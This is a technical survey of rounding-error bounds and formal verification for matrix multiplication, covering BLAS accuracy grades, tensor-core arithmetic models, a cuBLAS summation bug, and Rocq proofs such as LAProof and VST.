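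For n = 1024 in binary32, nu is 1024 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁴, and γₙ is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. If all the products are positive, each entry is accurate to about 0.006%. If they have different signs, the relative error can be much larger, because the bound is relative to the sum of the products' absolute values and not to the result. For the classifier with weights 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, the absolute values sum to about 2²⁵, so with n = 4 the bound allows an error of about 8. The exact answer is 2, and the two libraries returned 0 and 2. Both results satisfy the bound, so it doesn't determine the classifier's label.

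The bound is hard to improve without fixing the order. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that nearly reaches it. The first product is 1 and each of the others is u. Adding u to 1 gives a number halfway between two representable ones, which the processor rounds down to 1 every time, so a left-to-right sum loses all n − 1 small products. Adding in a balanced tree greatly lowers the bound, because each of 1,024 terms then goes through only 10 additions. Ordinary blocking also helps. An exercise in *Fundamentals of Computing* shows that summing two halves separately almost halves the bound, and with 32 blocks of 32 terms, no term goes through more than 63 roundings. A reordering that makes a library faster can therefore also make it more accurate.

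### Why the format of the sums matters

Suppose a library keeps its running sums in bfloat16, where u is 2⁻⁸. For n = 1024, nu is 4. The derivation requires nu to be less than 1, so it gives no bound.

Jeannerod and Rump, in *Improved Error Bounds for Inner Products in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, prove that γₙ can be replaced by nu for rounding to nearest, for any order of summation and any n. Rump, Bünger and Jeannerod, in *Improved Error Bounds for Floating-Point Products and Horner's Scheme*, note that this improvement also applies to matrix multiplication. A bound therefore exists even at nu = 4, but it is useless because it allows an error of four times the sum of the |aᵢ||bᵢ|, while a routine that always returned zero would have an error of at most that sum.

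If a program adds 1,024 ones from left to right in bfloat16, the sum stops growing at 256, which is 75% too low. The next number bfloat16 can represent after 256 is 258, so 257 lies halfway between the two and rounds back to 256.

Keeping the sums in binary32 fixes this, even if the inputs stay in bfloat16. A bfloat16 number has 8 significant bits, so the product of two has at most 16, which fits into binary32's 24 without rounding. Only the additions round, each with u = 2⁻²⁴, and the bound is again about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for n = 1024. If the library stores the result in bfloat16, that adds one rounding error of at most 0.4% of the result, regardless of the length of the sum. A specification for multiplying two bfloat16 matrices must therefore state the format of the sums.

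### Grades for fast algorithms

Users of closed libraries rarely know which algorithm they are getting. Demand for machine learning has led chip makers to build units that are very fast in low precision, and developers now use these units to imitate higher precision. To make the results comparable, Demmel and colleagues propose three grades, each with its own error bound:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & |\hat C - AB| \le f_A(n)\,\epsilon\,|A|\,|B| \\
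\text{B:}\quad & |\hat C - AB| \le f_B(n)\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{rowmax}(|A|)\,\mathrm{colmax}(|B|) \\
\text{C:}\quad & \|\hat C - AB\| \le f_C(n)\,\epsilon\,\|A\|\,\|B\|
\end{aligned}$$

Here ε is the unit roundoff of the output format, and each f(n) is a factor that grows no faster than a power of n. Grade A is the classical bound. Grade B allows the error in an entry of C to be as large as ε times the largest number in the corresponding row of A times the largest number in the corresponding column of B. Grade C instead uses the largest number anywhere in each matrix, which the double bars denote.

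A small example in double precision, where ε is 2⁻⁵³, shows how the grades differ. If a row of A is (1, 2⁻⁶⁰) and a column of B is (2⁻⁶⁰, 1), the exact entry of the product is 2⁻⁵⁹. Grade A requires almost all of its digits to be right. Grade B allows an error of around 2⁻⁵³, so the library can return zero. If some other row of A contains 2⁴⁰, grade C allows an error of around 2⁻¹³ in this entry, although the entry doesn't depend on that row.

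Strassen's algorithm is the best-known way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It divides each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it has to add blocks together first. One of the seven products, for instance, is (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂). These sums bring in numbers from unrelated rows and columns, which should cancel later, but their rounding errors remain. If those numbers are large, the errors can be larger than a small entry of the result. Better programming can't fix this, because any algorithm that satisfies the grade A bound needs on the order of n³ operations, according to a 1975 theorem by Miller that Demmel and colleagues cite. Strassen-like algorithms reach grade C. Scaling the rows of A and the columns of B beforehand raises them to grade B in theory, though in one test by Demmel and colleagues the scaled version narrowly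 missed the grade B limit.

Emulation is harder to grade because the grade depends on the data as well as the algorithm. In the scheme called Ozaki I, a program gives each row of A and each column of B a common exponent, splits the numbers into 8-bit integers and multiplies these exactly on the GPU's integer units. Ozaki II instead represents the integers by their remainders modulo several numbers. In both schemes, a small number loses digits or becomes zero if it shares a row with a very large one, so the worst case is grade B. But if the numbers in each row are of similar size, emulation can be more accurate than ordinary floating point.

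Demmel and colleagues first tried their tests on implementations whose grades they already knew. The table shows results for 32 × 32 matrices in double precision. The two error columns give the largest measured value of the factor f(n) in the bounds for grades A and B.

| Implementation | Wrong among 16 entries that should be zero or tiny | Measured f_A (limit 32) | Measured f_B (limit 1,024) | Grade |
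|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot products | 0 | 1.65 | 82 | A |
| Ozaki I | 8 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 163 | B |
| Ozaki II | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 35 | B |
| Strassen | 14 | 6 × 10²⁸⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸³ | C |

The figure for Ozaki I, 9 × 10¹⁵, is 1/ε, which means that an entry lost its entire value. The matrices are extreme, with numbers ranging from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰. Both Ozaki schemes received an A without that range.

They then graded five production libraries: Netlib's reference BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and NVIDIA's cuBLAS. All five earned an A, for square matrices with dimensions from 32 to 1,024 and for every range of numbers up to 2^±500. cuBLAS did so with emulation switched on. It inspects the input and falls back to ordinary double precision if emulation looks unsafe. When Demmel and colleagues deliberately gave it a false range for the numbers, its errors matched those of Ozaki I, so its grade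 is only as reliable as that inspection, which they did not test. (One of them works at NVIDIA, but the test code is public.)

These grades are encouraging for numerical computing but provide little evidence about neural networks. They cover only double precision, whereas most networks run in 16 or 8 bits and often multiply long, thin matrices with dimensions well above 1,024. A grade also doesn't specify the factor f(n), and a robustness proof needs a number for it. The measured factors stayed below n for every library that earned an A, so a cautious user could assume, without proof, that the bound holds with f(n) = n.

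The grade of GEMM carries over to other routines. Demmel and colleagues show that a GEMM of any grade can be used to build a triangular solver of the same grade, and vice versa, and that the remaining Level 3 routines reduce to these two. They also prove that a blocked Cholesky factorisation, a standard method for solving certain linear systems, keeps its strong error bound if its BLAS routines have grade A or B, but has only a weaker one if they have grade C.

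### Testing in place of proof

Demmel and colleagues would prefer a proof, but a proof needs the code, which vendors often keep secret. Testing every input is impossible. Even repeating a test on the same input proves little, because the library might use a different algorithm when the available hardware changes, or choose one at random.

They also worry about gaming, which they define as a library getting a higher grade than it deserves by using an algorithm that does well on the test cases but not on all difficult cases. Gaming need not be deliberate. They describe an open competition for the fastest GPU code for a related matrix problem, which drew 15,000 submissions, many of them faster than NVIDIA's own code. One top entrant declined an invitation to the organisers' event because he had read neither the problem statement nor the program that a language model had written for him. Some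 leading programs crashed when others tried them on matrix sizes outside the test set.

Their defence is to use difficult cases that take a lot of computation to recognise. The simplest test sets some rows of A and columns of B to zero and checks that the corresponding entries of C are exactly zero. Strassen's algorithm fails it because of leftover rounding errors, but a developer could detect the zero rows and columns with little computation and fill in the zeros afterwards. A harder version scatters the zeros so that only certain dot products are zero. An audience member at a talk pointed out that a program could pass this version by setting every very small result to zero, so the next version also includes tiny nonzero results.

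Such a test can prove that a library doesn't deserve the grade, but not that it does. Demmel and colleagues assume that a developer wants speed, and they argue that any check for test inputs fast enough to be worth using would also be triggered by many other inputs, which would slow the library down. They call this an intuition and invite others to find new ways to game the tests. A theorem can still assume the error bound as an explicit hypothesis supported by tests, much as TorchLean uses its contracts.

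### What bit-exactness requires of tensor cores

Specifying the exact bits requires knowing how the hardware rounds. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines this for ordinary additions and multiplications. On NVIDIA's tensor cores, the standard applies only in double precision, which neural networks seldom use. For the lower-precision formats, according to NVIDIA's PTX documentation, the "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified" (subnormal numbers are too small to keep full precision). TorchLean's bit-level model of binary32 therefore can't describe a product from a tensor core.

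Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, worked out the missing rules for three generations of GPUs (Volta, Turing and Ampere). They used an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that none exist. They wrote two possible designs as formulas, used the solver to find inputs on which the designs would give different results, and ran those inputs on a real GPU to see which design matched. Most of these searches took less than a second.

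In their model, a Volta or Turing tensor core computes one step of a dot product by multiplying four pairs of 16-bit numbers exactly and adding the products to a running sum. To add these five numbers, it finds the largest exponent among them, shifts the others right to match it, discards any bits that fall off the end, and adds the results like integers. It converts the sum back to a normal floating-point number only after adding all five. The order of the numbers within a step doesn't affect the result. Ampere works the same way with eight products, but keeps one more bit.

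Valpey and colleagues found that tensor cores do not always round toward zero, although earlier researchers had concluded from hand-made tests that they do. For 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, correct rounding toward zero gives the largest binary32 number below 2, but the tensor core shifts 2⁻⁴⁰ out of range before it subtracts, and returns 2. They also used the model to compare two published methods for getting binary32 accuracy out of 16-bit tensor cores. In under five minutes, the solver found an input on which the newer method, designed to be more accurate, is less accurate, although its results are better on average.

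The approach has two limits. The solvers don't scale well, and they failed to settle one question about carry digits in Ampere's nine-number sum within six hours. They can also only separate designs that somebody has thought of, as Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) object in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. Khattak and Mikaitis built software models of eleven GPUs, compared each model's output with the real hardware's on up to ten million random inputs, and corrected the model whenever the two differed.

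This turned up behaviour that nobody had looked for. On a V100, a Volta GPU, the sum of 2.25 and two products equal to 2⁻²³ depends on which multiplication produced the 2.25. The result is 2.25 + 2⁻²², which is exact, if it was 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it was 1 × 2.25. In the first case the hardware lines up the digits before normalising the product, so it keeps one more digit of the small numbers. The published algorithm of Valpey and colleagues treats each product as a single binary32 number, so it cannot capture this difference. Random testing also missed a special case involving extremely small products, which Khattak and Mikaitis learned of when a user reported a mismatch. With 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers there are about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

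Their models also show how much the arithmetic changes from one GPU to the next:

| GPU | Input format | Products per step | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | binary16 | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | binary16, bfloat16 | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | binary16, bfloat16 | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | 8-bit | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

*Hawkeye* (2026) supports the entry for the H100's 16-bit formats, also reporting a single step with 16 products and 25 internal digits, compared with 24 on the previous generation. AMD's chips vary even more. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), the first generation of AMD's CDNA line rounds each sum correctly, the second adds in pairs, and the third aligns all the numbers at once for 16-bit inputs but groups odd and even positions for 8-bit inputs.

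The 13 digits also affect error bounds. Suppose an H100 adds 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 2⁻¹⁴. If the running sum stays in the tensor core, every small product is discarded and the result is 1. The exact sum is about 1.062, so the error is almost 6%, nearly a thousand times the binary32 bound. Libraries can avoid this by regularly moving the partial sum into an ordinary binary32 register, but a proof would have to include that step. The number of digits also depends on the instruction. An older PTX instruction on the same GPU converts 8-bit inputs to binary16 and uses the more precise 16-bit circuits.

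### Recovering the order of addition in cuBLAS

A bit-exact specification must state both what one tensor-core step does and how the library arranges the steps. cuBLAS's developers have not published the arrangement in full. Yang and colleagues recovered it from outside the library using three numbers: L = 1024, −L, and r = 2⁻¹⁵, which is so small that adding it to L in binary32 leaves L unchanged.

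They put r first in a sum whose other terms were zero, then placed L and −L next to each other at successive positions. If the pair is in the same partial sum as r, r is lost to rounding when L is added, and the result is 0. If the pair is in a later partial sum, L and −L cancel before r is added, and the result is r. In a sum of 576 terms, the result was 0 until the pair reached position 192. After that it was r, except at position 383, where a boundary between partial sums separated L from −L and the result was again 0. So cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

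How cuBLAS splits a sum depends on the matrix sizes, so Yang and colleagues also queried its algorithm-selection function, more than eight million times for one family of routines. They then wrote GPU kernels that follow the rules they recovered. On 110,813 random matrix shapes in binary16 on a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, the kernels' results matched those of cuBLAS bit for bit in all but 60 cases.

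In those 60 cases the fault was in cuBLAS. For very long sums it sometimes leaves out the last few terms. With 8,648 terms, for example, it works in steps of 64, which gives 135 whole steps and 8 terms left over. It divides the 135 steps evenly among nine groups of threads and skips the remaining 8 terms, so multiplying two matrices of ones gives 8,640 instead of 8,648. The fault occurs in two versions of the library and on three kinds of GPU, although PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't use the affected routine.

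This is a plain bug, and a proof of equivalence over the reals would have exposed it. An error bound is a less sensitive test. For matrices of ones, the error of 8 is not far above the binary32 bound, nu times 8,648, which is about 4.5. The error is much larger if the missing terms contain the large numbers. The tests by Demmel and colleagues could not have found the bug, because they use double precision and stop at sums of 1,024 terms, while the shortest faulty sum on an H100 has 11,528. An exact copy of cuBLAS would leave out the same terms.

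Yang and colleagues assume that a tensor core adds the products within one step exactly and rounds once, which contradicts both hardware models described above. This does little harm for their purpose, because their kernels run on the same tensor cores as cuBLAS, so the same hardware arithmetic applies to both. Computing the same bits on another machine, or reasoning about them in a proof assistant, requires the more accurate models.

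Their measurements also suggest that fixing the order slows multiplication less than people fear. On larger products, the bit-exact kernels ran at 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated with no constraint on the order ran at 61–88%, so most of the gap to cuBLAS has other causes. Many optimisations don't affect the bits. For example, developers can change which thread computes which entry, or load data earlier, without changing the order in which any entry's terms are added.

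### NaN, infinity and overflow

The classical bound holds only if no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Underflow is easy to handle by adding a tiny constant to the bound for each product that is too small. Overflow is harder, because whether it happens can depend on the order of the additions. Demmel and colleagues give the example of adding x, x, 3, −x and −x, where x is more than half the largest finite number. Depending on the order, the result is infinity, minus infinity, NaN, 0 or the correct answer, 3. No error bound covers the first three, and under a specification that ignores rounding, the sum is the same in every order.

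For such cases, a group that includes several of them proposed in 2022 that an infinity or NaN that is in the input or arises during the calculation must appear in the output unless there is a clear mathematical reason why it should not. The rule doesn't specify which of the two appears, but it would still have helped the monitor that looks for margins below zero, since a program could check for both values before using a result.

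GEMM has an exception of this kind. The routine computes αAB + βC, where α and β are scalars, and if α is zero it doesn't read A or B. A NaN in A then has no effect, although in floating-point arithmetic zero times NaN is NaN. A specification must state this case separately, and a proof over the reals wouldn't reveal the omission if it were left out.

How far a NaN spreads also depends on the algorithm. With ordinary dot products, a NaN in one row of A can reach only the same row of C. Strassen's algorithm mixes rows, so the NaN reaches more of C. It can also produce NaNs from finite inputs. In one test where the exact answer was of moderate size, its intermediate products overflowed to infinity, and combining those infinities turned every entry into NaN. Tensor cores follow a different rule. In the model by Valpey and colleagues, a step returns NaN if any of its numbers is NaN or if it contains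 infinities of both signs.

Nobody has yet graded the libraries on any of these requirements. Demmel and colleagues plan a pass-or-fail test but have not written it, and they note that even Netlib's reference BLAS handles exceptional values inconsistently.

A proof can avoid most of the problem by restricting the inputs. No partial sum, in any order, can exceed the sum of the |aᵢ||bᵢ| by more than the rounding error. If n is 1,024 and no input is larger than M in absolute value, then 1024 × M² must stay far enough below the largest finite number to leave room for that error. In binary32 that allows M to be about 5.8 × 10¹⁷, far larger than any value in a working network. In binary16, whose largest finite number is 65,504, M has to be less than 8, and values above 8 are too common for a proof to assume they never occur.

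## How is a linear-algebra routine on a processor proved correct?

The most developed answer for ordinary processors is *LAProof* (Kellison, Appel and colleagues, 2023), a library of Rocq proofs about the operations that BLAS defines. The correctness proof has two parts. The first shows that a C program computes the same result as a short mathematical program written in Rocq, including rounding. The second shows that the mathematical program is accurate within a bound, and it doesn't depend on the C code. Combined in Rocq, the two theorems bound the error in the numbers that the C program leaves in memory.

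The split separates two hard kinds of proof: proofs about C, which deal with pointers, array bounds and integer overflow, and proofs about accuracy, which deal with inequalities between real numbers.

### The accuracy proof

LAProof models the inner product in one line of Rocq, which multiplies the entries of two vectors in pairs and adds the products from left to right. The definition takes addition and multiplication as parameters, so it gives the true inner product with exact operations on real numbers and the rounded one with floating-point operations. The floating-point operations come from Flocq, a Rocq library that defines the IEEE 754 formats and their rounding.

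Flocq also supplies a proved version of the rounding rule:

$$\mathrm{fl}(a\circ b)=(a\circ b)(1+\delta)+\epsilon,\qquad |\delta|\le u,\quad |\epsilon|\le\eta$$

The extra term ε accounts for underflow. Its magnitude is at most η, which is half the smallest positive number in the format (η = 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for binary32). The term can be omitted for additions, because a sum small enough to underflow is exact.

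The proof is an induction on the number of terms. Let s̃ₖ be the computed sum of the first k products. The claim is that

$$\tilde s_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_jb_j(1+\theta_j)+c_k,\qquad |\theta_j|\le h(k),\quad |c_k|\le g(k,k)$$

where h(k) = (1 + u)ᵏ − 1 and g(k, m) = kη(1 + h(m)). For k = 1, this follows from the rule for a single multiplication. To get from k to k + 1, the program multiplies the next pair, which brings in a factor 1 + δ and an ε. It then adds the product to the running sum, which multiplies everything by another factor 1 + γ with |γ| ≤ u. An old term's factor was within h(k) of 1 and is now within h(k + 1), because (1 + u)ᵏ(1 + u) = (1 + u)ᵏ⁺¹. The new product has only two such factors, so it also stays within that limit. The underflow part grows to at most (g(k, k) + η)(1 + u), which is no more than g(k + 1, k + 1).

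Kellison and colleagues state the result by moving the factors onto one of the vectors. The computed value is the exact inner product of b with a slightly different vector â, plus a tiny underflow term, and each âⱼ differs from aⱼ by a relative error of at most h(n). This is a backward error bound, since it expresses the error as a change to the input. It suits proofs about larger programs, because how strongly a problem reacts to changes in its input is a separate question from how the program rounds. The ordinary bound follows directly:

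$$|\mathrm{fl}(a\cdot b)-a\cdot b|\le h(n)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_jb_j|+g(n,n)$$

Here h(n) is slightly smaller than the textbook's γₙ, and it doesn't require n·u to be less than 1. The library also includes a proof of the bound for fused multiply-adds. For sparse vectors, the bound uses the number of nonzero entries in the sparser vector instead of n.

Code without loops doesn't need a hand-made induction. VCFloat, a tool built on Flocq, takes a range for each variable, inserts error terms δ and ε at every operation, checks that nothing overflows and derives a numerical error bound with a Rocq proof. *Towards Verified Rounding Error Analysis for Stationary Iterative Methods* (Kellison, Tekriwal and colleagues) applies it to one step of Jacobi's method, which solves a linear system by repeated approximation. For three unknowns with absolute values of at most 100, VCFloat proved that one step in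 binary32 has a rounding error of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in each unknown. Its successor, VCFloat2, also accepts nonstandard number formats (*FloatLib*, 2026), which is useful for machine learning.

### The proof about C

In C, the inner product is a short loop:

```c
double s = 0.0;
for (k = 0; k < n; k++)
    s = s + a[k] * b[k];
```

LAProof's proofs about C use the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a logic for C programs inside Rocq. The user states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. For every loop, the user also states an invariant, which is a statement that holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. A suitable invariant here is that k is between 0 and n, s equals the model's inner product of the first k entries, and the two arrays still contain a and b.

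The invariant holds at the start because the model gives 0 for empty vectors. Each pass preserves it because the C code and the model perform the same multiplication and addition, so they round identically. At the end k equals n, so s is the model's inner product of the whole vectors, and the argument uses no error bound.

VST also requires a proof that every access such as a[k] lies inside its array. The specification lists the memory that the function may use, and VST guarantees that the function changes nothing else. This prevents a routine from writing past the end of its output and damaging unrelated data.

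The C function that Kellison and colleagues verified multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. The matrix is stored in compressed sparse row (CSR) form, with one array for the nonzero values, another for their column numbers, and a third for where each row starts. The inner loop is like the one above, except that it uses fused multiply-adds and skips the zeros.

Skipping a zero entry can give a different result from multiplying by it. Zero times infinity is NaN, so a dense routine would return NaN where the sparse one might return an ordinary number. Even with finite inputs, adding a zero product can change −0 to +0. Kellison and colleagues therefore require finite inputs, and prove that each entry of the result either equals the dense model's, with +0 and −0 counted as equal, or is infinite or NaN in both. This is slightly weaker than bit-exact equivalence, but it is enough for the dense model's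 error bound to apply to the sparse routine.

### The combined theorem

Put together, the two proofs give roughly the following guarantee. Let M be a matrix with n columns and x a vector, both in binary64. Suppose that memory contains them in the expected layout, that their dimensions fit into C's unsigned integers, and that no entry is larger in absolute value than a limit B. Then, when the function returns, the output array contains a finite vector y with

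$$|y-Mx|\le h(n)\,|M|\,|x|+g(n,n)$$

in every entry.

The accuracy theorem assumes that the result is finite. A separate theorem rules out overflow by showing that the result is finite if every entry is below the limit B. B is approximately the square root of 2ᵉ/(n + 1), where 2ᵉ is just above the largest finite number. With a million columns, B is about 10¹⁵¹. In binary32 with 1,024 columns, it would be about 5.8 × 10¹⁷, the same limit as in the informal argument for matrix products.

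Overflow bugs can survive even in standard reference code. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) cites an overflow fix merged only in October 2026 into reference LAPACK, the standard library of solvers built on BLAS.

Such a function can also be checked with less effort. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) checks nearly identical C code with a tool that models floating-point numbers as real numbers, so it establishes equivalence only over the reals. The paper recommends this as a first pass to find bugs unrelated to rounding. That seems sensible, although a robustness proof would still need a bound like LAProof's.

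### What LAProof covers

The 2023 paper lists these operations:

| Operands | Operations in LAProof |
|---|---|
| Vectors | Inner product, sum, scaling, addition, αx + βy, two vector norms |
| Matrix and vector | Ax, αAx, αAx + βy |
| Matrices | αA, A + B, αA + βB, AB, αAB, and GEMM's αAB + βC |

The bounds for these operations apply to models in Rocq, and in that paper only the sparse version of Ax had a verified C program. The coverage of C code has since grown, and version 2.0 includes C programs for both dense and sparse matrices, according to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*. It depends on libValidSDP, a Rocq library that includes a module on Cholesky factorisation, as listed in Rocq Prover's *package coq-libvalidsdp* (2025). A research poster by Appel (2024) shows C code for Cholesky factorisation, a plain nest of loops under 20 lines long. The Bindel Group is working towards a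 proof of a finite-element program in C. It has VST specifications and proofs for functions on dense matrices, and Rocq models of Cholesky factorisation and the solver that uses it, but describes only a few of the program's modules as proved so far.

The GEMM theorem in the table is about a model that computes each entry as a left-to-right sum. It transfers to a C program that sums in the same order, but not to a fast library, which uses a different order.

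Machine-learning proofs in TorchLean can't simply import LAProof's theorems, because TorchLean's are in Lean and LAProof's are in Rocq. Someone would have to assume the Rocq result in Lean as an axiom or prove it again. Lean now has some of the groundwork. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe a library by Tunnell, released in September 2026, with proofs of error bounds for sums and dot products in binary32 and binary64.

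### Converting a sparse matrix

A program has to build a CSR matrix before multiplying by it. It usually starts from coordinate form (COO), a list of (row, column, value) triples in any order, where values that share a position are added together. Appel (2025), in *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion*, proved that a C program for this conversion is correct. The program sorts the triples, then goes through them once, merging duplicates and filling the three CSR arrays from left to right.

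The C code is about 40 lines long, not counting the sorting routine, which Appel had verified earlier. The definitions and lemmas took 1,571 lines of Rocq and the VST proof another 412, or more than 40 lines of proof for each line of C. Most of those lines concern the loop invariant, which has to describe a half-built matrix, including rows with no entries. To find the invariant, Appel gave it a name, attempted the proof, and wrote down every property the proof needed. He then looked for a definition with those properties.

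Appel found five bugs along the way. Four were off-by-one errors. The fifth came from an unsigned variable r, which is initialized to −1 to mean "before the first row" and therefore starts at the largest possible integer. The test `r+1 <= ri` works because r + 1 wraps round to zero, but the test `r < ri`, which looks equivalent, is wrong. He reports that he has never run the finished program.

The specification was also harder to get right than it looked, because the triples do not determine a single matrix. The floating-point sum of duplicates depends on the order in which they are added. If one position has the values 2⁵³, 1 and 1, the converted matrix may contain 2⁵³ or 2⁵³ + 2 there. Appel's solution is a relation called `sum_any`, which holds between a list of numbers and a result if some order and grouping of the additions, using each number once, produces that result. The program must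 return a matrix whose entries satisfy this relation. Two correct implementations can therefore return different bits, though Appel notes that one could write a stricter specification that prevents this.

Anyone relying on the theorem still has to read its statement. Appel counts four definitions to inspect, about 40 lines in total. Everything else is part of the proof, which Rocq has checked.

### From C to machine code

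A theorem about C source is of little use if the compiler changes what the program does. VST therefore uses the definition of C from CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the code it generates behaves as the source specifies. A tool called clightgen translates the C file into a Rocq object, and the user proves the theorem about that object. CompCert's correctness theorem then extends the result to the generated assembly code. The result still depends on the assembler, the linker and the formal description of the processor's instructions being correct.

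VST doesn't support all C code. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) concerns small arithmetic routines from the Linux kernel. Those routines pass structures by copying them, which VST can't handle, so the proof applies to a separately written C version that Linux could call through a thin wrapper. Proving an existing numerical library correct would probably involve similar rewriting.

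If someone compiles the same source with GCC instead, the proof no longer covers the machine code. For example, when the target processor has a fused multiply-add, GCC may by default merge the multiplication and addition in the loop above, which can change the bits of the result. LAProof's bound also covers the fused version, but that version no longer matches the model exactly.

CompCert and CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of Standard ML, traditionally translate floating-point code one for one. Each floating-point operation in the source becomes one operation in the machine code, as Becker (2022) explains in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Kernels*. The compilers do this because they must preserve the program's behaviour. Floating-point addition isn't associative, so a compiler that reordered a sum could change the result and make its own correctness theorem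 false.

The loss of speed can be large for sums. Suppose a processor takes four cycles to complete an addition but can start two vector additions per cycle, each performing eight additions. The loop above has a single running sum and must finish each addition before starting the next, so it completes one addition every four cycles. Code that spreads the work over enough separate running sums could complete 64 in the same time, if memory supplies the numbers fast enough.

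A programmer can recover some of the lost speed by writing several running sums in the C source, which CompCert will translate faithfully. Matrix multiplication is even easier, because the program can work on many entries of the result at once while keeping the order of addition within each entry. The eightfold speedup from vector instructions remains out of reach, because CompCert doesn't generate them from ordinary loops.

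### A verified compiler that may reorder

Becker's thesis allows reordering by letting a floating-point program have more than one correct result. In Icing, a language designed for this purpose, the programmer marks regions where the compiler may apply certain rewrites, such as replacing (a + b) + c with a + (b + c), and any result those rewrites can produce counts as correct. The compiler's theorem guarantees that the machine code returns one of these results. The rewrites resemble those that the unverified compilers GCC and LLVM use. RealCake, an extension of CakeML, builds Icing into the whole compiler, and Becker calls it the first fully verified optimising compiler for floating-point arithmetic.

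A permitted result could still be inaccurate, so RealCake also relates the optimised code to the original program interpreted over the real numbers. It translates the optimised code into input for FloVer, a checker that has itself been proved correct. FloVer then confirms a bound on the rounding error for inputs in a given range. This gives the user an error bound that includes the effect of the compiler's reordering, which a robustness proof needs.

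So far this works for small numerical programs. Fountoulakis and colleagues note that Daisy, the analysis tool whose certificates FloVer checks, is among the tools that handle straight-line code or loops with a fixed bound. A GEMM for matrices of any size would need an inductive proof like LAProof's, and blocking it for a processor's cache is a much larger transformation than rewriting an expression.

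Becker also covers exponentials and similar functions, which neural networks need, as in the softplus example, but BLAS does not provide. The tool libmGen compiles such a function to floating-point machine code and proves how the result relates to the real-valued function. Another tool, Dandelion, checks the polynomial that approximates the function. This polynomial can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose routine because it only has to be accurate for the inputs the program will use.

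### What an optimised library adds

OpenBLAS and Intel's oneMKL offer the operations in LAProof's table for dense matrices, but their code looks very different. A fast GEMM cuts the matrices into blocks that fit into the processor's cache. It then "packs" each block, copying the numbers into a buffer in the order it will use them. A small inner routine, usually specific to one processor and often written in assembly, multiplies strips of the packed blocks and keeps the partial sums in vector registers. Several threads share the work on the blocks. At run time, the library selects the version of the code that suits the processor.

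Each of these techniques adds something to prove:

| Technique | What a proof has to show |
|---|---|
| Blocking | The blocks cover every product exactly once, including the leftovers at the edges, and the specification permits the new grouping |
| Packing | Each position in the buffer contains the right matrix entry, and the buffer is large enough |
| Vector instructions | Each instruction does what a formal definition prescribes for every number in the register |
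| Hand-written assembly | The instructions compute the right values and leave the caller's registers and memory intact |
| Threads | No two threads write to the same place, and all of them finish before the routine returns |
| Run-time dispatch | Every version is correct, and the library selects only versions that the processor can run |

Blocking can easily introduce ordinary bugs, such as the one that made cuBLAS omit leftover terms from very long sums. Appel's `sum_any` relation already provides most of the specification that a blocked GEMM needs. It allows any grouping, and the standard error bound holds for all of them, so a proof would only have to show that each entry's sum uses every product once. However, the relation would need to be extended to fused multiply-adds, which optimised code uses heavily and which don't round the product before adding it.

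On a processor, multithreading changes the proof less than one might expect. VST attaches permissions to pieces of memory, so a specification can let all threads read A and B while giving each thread sole permission to write its own part of C. If the threads also split the sum for a single entry of C, the specification must also allow for the order in which they combine their partial sums.

Assembly and vector instructions leave a bigger gap in the proof, because VST and CompCert's theorem both apply to C. An inner routine written with them needs a different kind of proof, and a library with a dozen versions of that routine for different processors needs a dozen such proofs, although the versions may share the code for blocking and packing. Intel doesn't publish oneMKL's source code, so outsiders would have to work from the machine code alone.

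### Hand-tuned assembly with a proof

Cryptographers have already proved processor routines correct for integer arithmetic. Amazon Web Services maintains s2n-bignum, a library for arithmetic on the large integers used in cryptography. Its routines are hand-written x86 and ARM assembly, and each comes with a proof in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs are about the machine code bytes, so they do not rely on the assembler being correct.

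HOL Light contains a formal model of the processor, which defines how each instruction changes the registers, the status flags and the memory. A typical theorem assumes that the code is in memory and that certain registers point to the numbers a and b. It concludes that the code will finish with the product ab in the output area, having changed only the registers and memory that the theorem lists. Loops need invariants, as they do in VST. Amazon uses these routines in its own cryptographic library, so the proofs cover code that engineers wrote for speed.

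Integers make the specification much simpler. Integer addition is associative, so every order of the additions gives the same answer, and the equation "the output is ab" fixes every bit. An engineer can rearrange the code and prove the same theorem again, without having to choose between a bit-exact specification and an error bound or decide how to handle NaN, infinity and negative zero. The integers are also modest in size, typically a few hundred to a few thousand bits, so many routines handle one fixed size with few or no loops and don't need threads, packing or cache blocking.

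LAProof's way of dividing the proof suggests how to combine the two approaches. A proof in the style of s2n-bignum would show which products the assembly adds and that it uses each of them once. An error theorem like LAProof's would then bound the rounding error. The processor model would need formal definitions of floating-point vector instructions, with the rounding that Flocq describes.

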